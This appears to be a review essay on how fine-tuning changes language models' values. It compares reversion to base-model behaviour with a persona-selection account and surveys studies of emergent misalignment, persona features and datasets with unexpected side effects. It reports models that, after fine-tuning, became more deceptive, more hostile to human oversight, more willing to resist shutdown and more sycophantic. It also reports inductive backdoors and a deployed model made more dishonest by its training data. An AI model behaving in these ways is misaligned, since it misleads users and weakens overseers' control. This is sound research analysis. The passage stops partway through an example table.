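Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked four models' answers on contested issues through post-training. They started with the base versions of Llama-3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen-3 (4 and 8 billion). Their test had 550 questions, 50 on each of eleven topics such as immigration, abortion, the death penalty and religion. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. A model's value v for a topic is the average of these probabilities over all its answers on that topic.

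Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance s between two points in training, t and t′:

M_s = v_s(t′) − v_s(t)

Drift time is the fraction of training steps before the stance comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest level. "Drift" here covers any change, whether or not the trainer intended it.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each base model separately on two popular instruction datasets. WildChat contains conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Alpaca hardly changed that probability (0.01) but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The other models and topics showed the same contrast.

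The datasets lean the same way. Among the WildChat conversations closest in subject to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the matching Alpaca examples were supportive. Refusals made up 62% of a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations. Someone who trains a model on WildChat to follow instructions therefore also teaches it an older chatbot's reluctance to discuss politics.

Because these runs began with base models, every change was a move away from the base model's behaviour. They show that different data can produce different behaviour from the same base model, but not what happens to earlier post-training when a model is fine-tuned further. The next experiment comes closer to testing that, because Bhatia and colleagues applied preference training to the fine-tuned models. They used two public collections of paired answers, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three methods: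 DPO; PPO, a reinforcement learning method with a penalty for moving far from the earlier model; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the earlier model. They report minimal change, which understates some of their results. On UltraFeedback, for instance, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20. They suggest the shifts were generally small because the better and worse answers in these collections differ mostly in style and rarely in stance.

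To test this, they had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then trained on the same pairs in two ways, marking the supporting answer as better in one and the opposing answer as better in the other. The table gives the results of DPO on the smaller Llama after WildChat. Each cell lists the changes in the probability of support, neutrality and opposition, in that order.

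| Topic | Supporting answers preferred | Opposing answers preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration | +0.53 / −0.51 / −0.02 | −0.06 / −0.40 / +0.46 |
| Abortion | +0.84 / −0.86 / +0.02 | −0.05 / −0.85 / +0.90 |
| Climate action | +0.44 / −0.41 / −0.02 | −0.40 / −0.17 / +0.57 |
| Death penalty | +0.30 / −0.23 / −0.08 | −0.01 / −0.79 / +0.81 |

Swapping the labels moved the same model in opposite directions. Opposition rose on all eleven topics when the opposing answers were labelled as better, and support rose on every topic except racism when the supporting answers were. Neutral answers became rarer in both cases, which reversed some of the effect of training on WildChat, and a proponent of reversion could count that as a return toward the base model. But the two runs could not both have returned to the base model's position on abortion, because one ended with at least an 84% probability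 of supporting it and the other with at least a 90% probability of opposing it.

The training method determined how much the model's stances changed. With the same pairs, PPO changed no immigration stance by more than 0.08, though weakening its penalty allowed larger changes. SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.15 when the data favoured it, but raised opposition by only 0.02 when the data did not. A dataset with a clear lean can therefore have little effect on a model's stance.

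### Effects beyond the subject of the data

In those experiments, the training data took positions on the topics of the test, so it is not very surprising that the models adopted them. The results are more striking when the data never mention the behaviour that changes. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give bird names from the 19th century. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes the model as then acting as if it were from the 19th century in general.

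As with the imagined sea captain, a simple return to the base model's default does not predict this result, because a base model usually gives a modern answer to a question with no date attached. Removing post-training cannot restore a Victorian default that post-training never suppressed. Reversion also does not explain why old bird names have a different effect from current ones, since both are short factual answers in the same format. The effects differ because of what the names imply about when the speaker lived. Inferring the period from the names depends on pretraining, which is why some researchers explain the result as the selection of a persona, but the new data made the Victorian period the model's default.

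The bird names are one of many examples. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, list six datasets from the same paper, with effects that include a pro-Israel slant. They also found hundreds of other datasets that make a model answer as if it lived in the 19th century. Of these, 85% had that effect on all five other models they tried, from two model families. Single runs are less dependable. Some datasets lost their effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again, and they note that Betley and colleagues had observed the same.

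Terry's own experiment is a counter-example. Terry fine-tuned the post-trained Qwen2.5-32B separately on two sets of about 100 examples, each a question about the model's favourite sports team with a one-line answer. The teams came from the American South in one set and from coastal states in the other. Terry expected the southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal. Both models' political answers changed, sometimes drastically. The starting model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, while both fine-tuned models occasionally gave it a 1. But the two fine-tuned models answered most questions similarly, and neither leaned clearly left or right.

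Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, which the starting model usually denied having, or may have become less coherent. Either would be a general effect of the training, largely unrelated to which teams the data named. Similarly, Ye and colleagues found that 67% of the 64 datasets they examined most closely made models more likely to resist being shut down, whatever other effects the datasets had. They think this happened because the fine-tuned models engaged with questions that the starting model had answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. If models became less reticent in both studies, that fits the idea that fine-tuning undoes some of the effects of post-training. But neither study ran the base models, so it is unknown whether the fine-tuned models' answers moved closer to those of the base models.

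Defenders of the data-led view can reply that Terry's two datasets both contained blunt one-line opinions, and that this shared feature set the direction. That may well be right. But any dataset has many features, and if defenders can pick the relevant one after seeing the result, the view can explain any outcome and therefore predicts nothing. For the view to be useful, they have to specify in advance which features will matter.

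### Thirteen flawed datasets compared

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) make a more systematic comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which presents a benchmark for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight openly available assistants on each of thirteen flawed datasets, which included insecure code, false mathematics, and bad advice on medicine, law, finance and car repair. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out any item from the same domain as the training data, so requests for malware did not count for a model trained on insecure code.

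For each behaviour b, they compared its rate r in the derivative model M′ with its rate in the starting model M, and divided the difference by the room left for an increase:

Δ_b = (r_b(M′) − r_b(M)) / (1 − r_b(M))

A rise from 60% to 80% gives a shift of 0.5, because it covers half the remaining distance to 100%. A negative shift means the behaviour became rarer.

The benchmark also has benign controls. For twelve of the thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained another copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones. The control for insecure code used secure code with mostly different prompts. These are the average shifts:

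| Behaviour | Flawed data | Benign control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Hostility to human oversight | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 |
| Average | 0.233 | −0.023 |

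The control models barely moved, and on deception they improved. If further training alone sent models back toward their base behaviour, the controls should have drifted too. The one large exception was a Ministral model trained on secure code, which shifted by 0.275. The controls' general stability seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that ordinary instruction data weaken refusals. The results may differ because the studies used different kinds of "benign" data. Alpaca is a general collection of tasks, whereas the control datasets here give good answers to the same questions that the flawed datasets answer badly, and may well have reinforced the models' post-training. The training here was also light, with a low learning rate and updates only to a small set of added parameters.

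Different datasets produced different profiles. The insecure-code and mathematics derivatives both scored zero on average on the eight open questions used in earlier work on emergent misalignment. But on the benchmark, insecure code had raised discrimination by 0.18 and false mathematics had raised deception by 0.31. Among the 1,317 pairs of derivatives with identical scores on the open questions, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what chance would produce. Some of these pairs also had different starting models, so not all of that gap comes from the data.

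The profiles also have a lot in common. Deception showed the largest shift for nine of the thirteen datasets. This is partly a product of the formula, since the starting models already gave deceptive answers 40% to 70% of the time and a modest rise takes up much of the remaining room. For Gemma-4-31B, an increase of 12 percentage points became a shift of 0.425. Domingues and colleagues also found that a single component explained 77.5% of the variation in the shifts after they subtracted each dataset's average profile. Because of that subtraction, the figure describes how the models differed in their response to the same data and doesn't show that all flawed data had the same effect.

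The benchmark did not include base models, so its results cannot rule out that the increase in deception was partly a return to pretrained behaviour. If so, training on bad answers must have triggered the return, because training on good answers to the same questions reduced deception. This explanation is much narrower than the claim that fine-tuning in general returns models toward pretrained behaviour.

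### Whether pretraining still shows through

The main objection to the data-led view is that models keep tendencies from pretraining whatever their later data contain. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping instruction datasets between pretrained models. They trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in each fine-tuned model, such as the framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes the decision. They compared the models' 32 scores to see whether these were more alike among models with the same pretraining or among models with the same instruction data.

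To answer it, they used the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a grouping fits. For each model, a is its average distance to the other members of its group and b is its average distance to the members of the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the groups are compact and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and random groupings averaged 0.014. Llama-2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 and ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations, also clustered by pretrained model.

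Supporters of the data-led view can reply that the study tested reasoning biases, which may behave differently from values. They would also not expect a large difference between the two datasets, because both were broad instruction collections and neither was designed to teach a particular bias. Bhatia and colleagues' pairs with swapped labels are a better test of the effect of data that clearly favour one position. Even the higher score, 0.104, means that the groups overlapped heavily. When Itzhak and colleagues compared the models scenario by scenario instead of averaging over each bias, the scores were closer, at 0.066 against 0.034, and both groupings were significantly better than chance.

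Pretraining can influence a fine-tuned model without the model reverting to its pretrained behaviour. On one test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the base models scored close to zero, with 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their original fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the datasets were swapped, most of the models' scores kept the same sign as that of the original fine-tuned model from their pretrained family. Pretraining evidently affected which way each model moved, but both moved well away from the base model's behaviour. Itzhak and colleagues explain this with a latent bias that pretraining creates and fine-tuning brings out. If they are right, someone who knew only the base model's scores or only the instruction data would have predicted the results badly.

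*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) presents a harder problem for the data-led view. It reports applying the same fine-tuning on insecure code to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pretraining went on. Since the fine-tuning data were identical, they alone cannot have set the direction in this case. The paper conjectures that the internal representations behind such generalisation can suddenly break or recover during pretraining.

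Finished models appear to be more consistent in the direction of the shift, though not in its strength. In Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, the average shift over the thirteen datasets ranged from 0.565 for a Ministral model to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, whose unusual architecture may have limited what the added parameters could change. The order of the models was similar from one dataset to another. A reasonable reading is that a dataset's effect depends on what the model has learned to associate with it, and that large models from different developers have learned much the same associations. On that reading, the effect would require pretraining, but fine-tuning would not be returning the model to its pretrained behaviour.

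### What "arbitrary" can mean

If a dataset usually has the same effect on different models, then the resulting values are not arbitrary in the sense of being random. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the spread of a trained trait to new subjects follows a regular pattern. They fine-tuned five assistants from four model families to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, or to flatter the user excessively. They then compared how often the trait appeared on the training subject (p_in) with how often it appeared on another subject (p_out). For each pair of subjects, the results from different models and training settings fell near a single line:

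Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. If α is −1 and β is 0.5 for some pair of subjects, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject about 31% of the time. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 98% of the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject about half the time.

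Mukherjee and colleagues also used the line from four models to predict the fifth. The median R², the share of the variation that the predictions accounted for, was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Changing which layers they trained could alter the line's slope. Unsafe medical advice spread less to questions about home repairs when they updated only the last three layers than when they updated only the first three. The method also needs the trait's rate on the training subject, which a trainer can measure only after training.

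Ye and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for a much wider range of data. Of their 6,575 datasets with surprising side effects, 72% had the same effect on all five other models, which led them to conclude that such effects are largely properties of the data. The share fell to 53% for the datasets whose effects were hardest to guess. Side effects can be predicted to a degree before training. The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) correctly predicted a sharp rise in one unintended behaviour but underestimated it, giving a rate of 23.2% when the actual rate after training was 63.4%. Filters that looked for suspicious words or meanings in the data predicted no change.

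People find it difficult to predict how fine-tuning on a dataset will change a model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read datasets and choose, from a list of eight behaviours, one that each dataset would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. A frontier model was right 86% of the time, but much of its advantage came from often choosing resistance to shutdown, which most of the datasets caused.

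A model's values can therefore be predictable from the data and still bear no relation to what the trainer wanted. For example, Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic used a dataset of business skills to train Claude Opus 4.7, a deployed model, and that the data turned out to have made it more dishonest.

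## The view that training selects among characters learned in pretraining

Fine-tuning on a dataset can change a model's answers on subjects the dataset never mentions, often in the same way across different models. Marks and colleagues explain this with the persona selection model, which they trace to others' work from 2022 onward. To predict the next words of a novel, a speech or a forum thread, a base model has to represent the people behind those words, including what they believe and want. Post-training then determines what sort of character responds to users. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant, and on their account, further training changes a model's values by changing who the Assistant is.

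### Training examples as evidence

Pretraining leaves the model with many possible Assistants, some more probable than others. A training example consists of a request x and a reply y. Training on it makes the characters who would give that reply to that request more probable, and the other characters less so. Marks and colleagues put this in words. In symbols it is Bayes' rule, with c standing for a character:

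P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

After training on the example, each character's probability is proportional to its previous probability multiplied by the chance that the character would have written the reply. Training still leaves a range of characters, which the content of each conversation narrows further.

Suppose a post-trained model has only three possible Assistants, and the training example is code with a security hole that the user did not ask for. The probabilities here are invented.

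| Character | Before training | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | After one example | After two examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 97% | 2% | 66% | 8% |
| Sarcastic | 2% | 20% | 14% | 17% |
| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 20% | 75% |

For the malicious character, 0.01 × 0.6 gives 0.006. Dividing by the total for all three characters, 0.0294, gives 20%.

Now suppose that the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a class on computer security. The careful and malicious characters would each write it 90% of the time, and the sarcastic one 70% of the time. After one such example, the probabilities are 97.4% for the careful character, 1.6% for the sarcastic one and 1.0% for the malicious one, almost unchanged. The same code is no longer evidence of malice, because a careful assistant would also have written it. This fits the control experiment by Betley and colleagues, in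 which models trained on requested insecure code did not become misaligned. Developers now use this effect deliberately in a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they reword training prompts so that the unwanted behaviour counts as following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare it to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

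Taken literally, the example predicts more misalignment than was observed. By the tenth insecure reply, the malicious character would have a probability above 99.9%, yet even after thousands of such replies, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only a minority of the time. A reader's comment under the post suggests what may be missing from the example. Most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but badly trained, so insecure code should mainly indicate carelessness. If the example also includes a careless but friendly coder, with a starting probability of 10% (leaving 87% for the careful character) and the same 60% chance of writing insecure code, the malicious character's probability rises from 1% to 7% after one insecure reply. It can never pass 9%, however many insecure replies follow, because the careless coder is just as likely to write them and started out ten times as probable.

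The reader went further, arguing that if the models had stayed friendly, supporters would have counted that as a success for the theory too. Marks and colleagues reply that only the change from the starting model matters, and that even in the four-character example malice becomes more common. They also dispute that the data look like ordinary carelessness, since they estimate that about a sixth of the examples needlessly insert a command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. The reader answered that careless programmers do this all the time, but conceded that the result with old bird names is harder to explain away. The theory can be used to predict which characters should become more probable, but the exchange exposes a real weakness in it, because the size of the effect depends on probabilities that nobody has measured and most of the theory's successes so far are explanations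 of results that were already known.

### Selection without return

According to the persona selection model, a language model learns characters in pretraining, and the new data determine which one it adopts. Marks and colleagues hold that later training refines the Assistant roughly within the space of characters the model already has. The adopted character need not be the base model's usual one, as with the imagined sea captain.

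In the three-character example, suppose that the base model, when given a chat to continue, plays the careful character 60% of the time, the sarcastic one 30% and the malicious one 10%. Post-training raises the careful character to 97%. One insecure example lowers it to 66%, close to its share in the base model. A second lowers it to 8% and raises the malicious character to 75%, far above its share in the base model. All three characters came from pretraining, but their proportions moved past those of the base model. A researcher who measured only how often the careful character appeared, and stopped after the first example, would report reversion.

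A strict Bayesian reading also implies that examples every character would produce equally often should leave the Assistant unchanged, because new evidence adds to old evidence and never erases it. Yet fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data weakens refusals. A defender can answer that the replies in a dataset such as Alpaca nearly always comply, which makes them evidence for an Assistant that complies with everything. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for a trick in which a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests. This is plausible, but neural networks also forget, and nothing in Bayes' rule corresponds to forgetting. Selection and reversion could therefore both occur in one training run.

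A finished assistant can also show base-model behaviour without any retraining. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued them as if they came from a programmer's notebook file instead of writing a poem. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar inside a chat, answering the query "{prompt}" with many lines of computer code. In such cases the text no longer looks like a conversation, and the model stops writing the Assistant's lines.

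### How far Marks and colleagues press the claim

Marks and colleagues are confident that the Assistant's character is an important influence on the model's behaviour, but unsure how fully it explains that behaviour. They do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character across all contexts, or that the model portrays it without error. They also accept that post-training can teach skills that no character in the pretraining data had, such as using Anthropic's format for calling software tools. They describe this as the model learning that the Assistant has the skill.

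Researchers have considered a stricter version of this view, in which fine-tuning only updates the probabilities of hypotheses the base model already held. They find it somewhat too strong, partly because of an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote an unfinished user message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin toss: a dice problem for heads, or a script for poisoning a city's water for tails. When the model completed the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave each side about 50%. A pure predictor would have no reason to favour either side, so post-training had affected how the model completed the user's words as well as the Assistant's. Researchers have also found that a small share of internal features exist only in post-trained models, many of them linked to refusals or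 to questions about the model's emotions.

Marks and colleagues also allow that a model could have goals that belong to none of its characters. For example, if a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged, the model might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters cared about it. Marks and colleagues expect very large post-training runs to give such mechanisms more opportunity to develop, although they saw no sign that their theory predicted behaviour any worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Their theory is least certain for heavily retrained derivatives such as Cursor's coding agent.

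### Features that correspond to characters

If characters from pretraining produce these changes, researchers should be able to find traces of those characters inside the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such traces in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. A language model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild these activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Each feature corresponds to one direction in the space of activations, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on a sample of GPT-4o's pretraining data and obtained 2.1 million features.

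They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They tried steering with each of the top 1,000 features, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model ran. Ten features stood out because adding any of them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

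Wang and colleagues call the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents and, in chat data, to attempts to talk a model into playing a lawless persona. The change in its activation alone separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers in tests.

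Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, and a sarcastic character is one of the alternatives that Marks and colleagues propose for insecure code. Which features became active depended on the training data. Cartoonishly wrong advice increased the activation of a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and models trained on it gave more absurd or satirical answers. Subtly wrong advice increased the activation of a feature for understatement. Such characters, including a "bad boy persona", also appeared in the written reasoning of some models that Wang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to give bad advice. Reinforcement learning supplies only a score for each answer, which is far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

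They also repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. It became about as misaligned as the standard version, so the loss of safety training can't be the main cause.

The method is biased towards finding inherited features, however, because an autoencoder trained on pretraining text describes every change in terms of features that occur in such text. It would miss a feature that fine-tuning had created. Marks and colleagues add that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look more favourable to their theory than it is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which uses its own interventions to support a version of the selection view, notes that a feature's number identifies it only within the autoencoder that produced it.

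*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from copies of a model saved during pretraining. Directions from early copies also steered the post-trained model toward the same traits. This is good evidence that the traits exist before post-training and survive it, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning works by activating them.

### From features back to documents

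Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which produced misalignment rates between 17% and 35% on eight open-ended questions. They also trained a copy of each model on good advice about the same subject and compared the two versions to cancel out changes caused by the subject alone.

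Most of the features that differed had no obvious connection with values. Among those with a connection, harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. Vetter and colleagues selected 126 features for steering, and 25 of them induced misalignment. The most powerful one activates on attempts to put a model into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Steering with it raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. Steering with randomly chosen features caused almost no misalignment.

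The 62% figure shows what the feature can do when researchers activate it artificially, but it is weak evidence of how much the feature contributed to the fine-tuned model's behaviour. The features that fine-tuning strengthened most were no better at inducing misalignment than the others. Fine-tuning also weakened some features, including one in Llama that responds to claims of being an assistant. Strengthening that feature alone cut the misalignment rate after medical training from 23% to 2%. This could mean that harmful data cause reversion by weakening the assistant character that post-training built. But the same data also strengthened features for manipulation and jailbreak characters, which the loss of the assistant character alone would not obviously explain. Vetter and colleagues did not measure the features in base models, so their results can't rule out that both changes bring the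 model closer to its base model.

Vetter and colleagues next asked what kind of pretraining text these features come from. The models' own pretraining data are not public, so they ranked one million web documents from an open corpus by how strongly each activated the features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a wide range of mocking or ironic writing. If pretraining on such text forms the characters, training on more of it might bring them out. They tested this with the documents for three of the features, in two forms. For the first, they cleaned up the human-written text and added a matching request. For the second, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new request and reply inspired by each document.

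The human-written text did not work: the highest misalignment rate it produced was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The synthetic pairs raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 10.4%, with under 10% of its answers incoherent, and pairs based on Gemma 3's documents also worked on Gemma 2. Pairs inspired by random documents produced a rate of only 4.0% in Gemma 3 under the same settings. The villainous content therefore mattered, but it was not enough on its own.

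Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant role. That would fit the persona selection model well, since a web page about a villain is weak evidence that the Assistant is one. They caution that the synthetic pairs might also have worked because of some property of machine-written text. When they trained the models on the raw web pages, the outputs often came to resemble web text instead of answers. This superficially resembles a return to pretrained behaviour, but it did not produce coherent misalignment.

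### Whether one character explains the behaviour

A person who gives harmful advice out of malice should be malicious in other ways too, and should perhaps know it. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is unified in the same way, because the changed behaviour is coherent and persistent, whereas scattered errors would be patchy. Mukherjee and colleagues found a linear relationship between a trait's strength on one subject and its strength on another, which also suggests a common cause whose influence varies by subject.

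Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, directly tested whether the persona is unified. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model 350 questions, ten times each. They also showed each model descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and asked which it resembled more.

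| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | How often the model chose the misaligned description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row coherent personas and the others inverted personas. In another test, each model was shown one of its own answers next to an invented alternative and asked to pick the one it was more likely to give. The model trained on risky financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The model trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same division, but less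 sharply.

This doesn't refute the persona selection model, since Marks and colleagues never claimed that the Assistant must be coherent. A programmer who secretly sabotages code might even be expected to deny it. But people who give subtly bad medical advice also hide what they are doing, and the models trained on such advice admitted to being misaligned. Weckauff and colleagues prefer another explanation, that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind the model's description of itself. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for these two sets of traits were nearly at right angles inside every model, as one would expect if they can vary separately.

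If that is right, fine-tuning selects bundles of traits more than whole characters, and the theory loses some of its predictive power. The theory is appealing because a trainer can ask what sort of person would write the data and infer the rest of the model's behaviour from that person, but the trainer can infer less when traits separate more freely.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) challenges the idea that fine-tuning changes a model's character at all. It reports that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to test questions that lay closer to the centre of the fine-tuning data, as measured in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. Prompting a model to play an evil persona produced a different pattern, and no single direction for misalignment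 carried over from one fine-tuned model to another. A defender of the persona selection model can reply that a character may be more apparent on some subjects than others. Weckauff and colleagues also found that a detector for harmful behaviour built on one fine-tuned model worked well on the rest, which suggests that the models share more structure than *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports. Still, the dependence of harm on distance is a useful prediction that the persona selection model does not make by itself.

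*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that training a model to speak as a particular character made it fluent in that character's style but hardly changed which statements it internally represented as true, whereas emergent misalignment changed those representations well beyond the subject of the training data. So if fine-tuning on bad advice does select a character, the model takes it on more deeply than an ordinary role. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tries to refine the selection view accordingly, proposing that how far a learned behaviour spreads depends on the relationship between the model's default persona and the one the training context evokes.

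### When the characters themselves degrade

This view assumes that fine-tuning changes which character a model plays but leaves the set of available characters intact. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages that set. They had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models) answer a 30-question moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. The models answered each question ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5. They compared each starting model with one copy trained on insecure code and another trained on secure code.

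After training on insecure code, the characters' answers moved to the ends of the scale. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of its answers before training, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. Its answers also became less stable, with repeated answers differing by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with two after secure code and none before training. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a test of general knowledge, so they hadn't become generally incompetent.

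A shift toward a toxic character doesn't easily explain these results. When Costa and Vicente told the starting models to play toxic characters, the models rated care and fairness low. When given no role, most of the models fine-tuned on insecure code rated both highly, along with nearly everything else.

Costa and Vicente also looked inside one of the Qwen models. They recorded its activations for 1,000 characters and calculated how many directions the differences between characters occupied, using a measure called the participation ratio:

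PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. The ratio is 50 if the variation is spread evenly over 50 directions, and 1 if it all lies along one. Moving every character the same distance in a sinister direction would leave the ratio unchanged. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the ratio in the last layer was 10.5% lower than in the starting model. This drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the drop after fine-tuning on secure code.

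The evidence for collapse is mixed. The participation ratio fell by a small amount on average across all 94 layers, and this result comes from a single training run for each dataset. Much of the instability also appeared after benign training. A measure of how repeatable the answers were fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, and by 60% after training on secure code. The average answers of different characters moved 70% further apart, which seems to count against the characters blurring together, but Costa and Vicente attribute this to the more extreme ratings. The same changes were much smaller after gentler training on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

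If collapse is a large part of emergent misalignment, the resulting values may belong to no character that the base model could play, and it will not be possible to predict them by asking who would have written the training data. Collapse would not be reversion either, unless base models are equally poor at keeping characters apart, which Costa and Vicente did not test. They propose an experiment that could separate selection from collapse by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers when it plays other characters. If the Assistant still turned hostile while the other characters stayed distinct, selection could happen without collapse.

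## Whether misaligned fine-tuned models resemble their base models

Neither Vetter and colleagues nor Costa and Vicente ran the base models behind their misaligned fine-tuned models, so their results don't show how closely the fine-tuned models resemble their base models. Two other studies compare them directly, but the results are easy to misread because a fine-tuned model can match its base model on one trait and differ from it on most others.

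### Measuring a return

Suppose a researcher scores three models on the same traits and writes the scores as three lists: a for the starting model, b for the base model and d for the derivative. Complete reversion would take the scores from a to b. The return fraction measures how far along that line the derivative has gone:

return fraction = (d − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|²

The dot means multiplying the two lists of differences trait by trait and adding up the products. |b − a|² is the sum of the squared differences between the base and starting models. A fraction of 0 means the derivative has made no net movement toward the base model, 1 means it has moved all the way, more than 1 means it has overshot, and a negative fraction means it has moved away.

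The return fraction ignores any sideways movement. To take that into account, the researcher can square the cosine of the angle between the derivative's movement and the line to the base model:

share = ((d − a)·(b − a))² / (|d − a|² × |b − a|²)

This gives the share of the derivative's (squared) movement that reversion explains. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Trait | Starting model (a) | Base model (b) | Derivative (d) |
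| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 95 | 55 | 75 |
| Honesty | 80 | 60 | 82 |
| Support for immigration | 50 | 50 | 70 |

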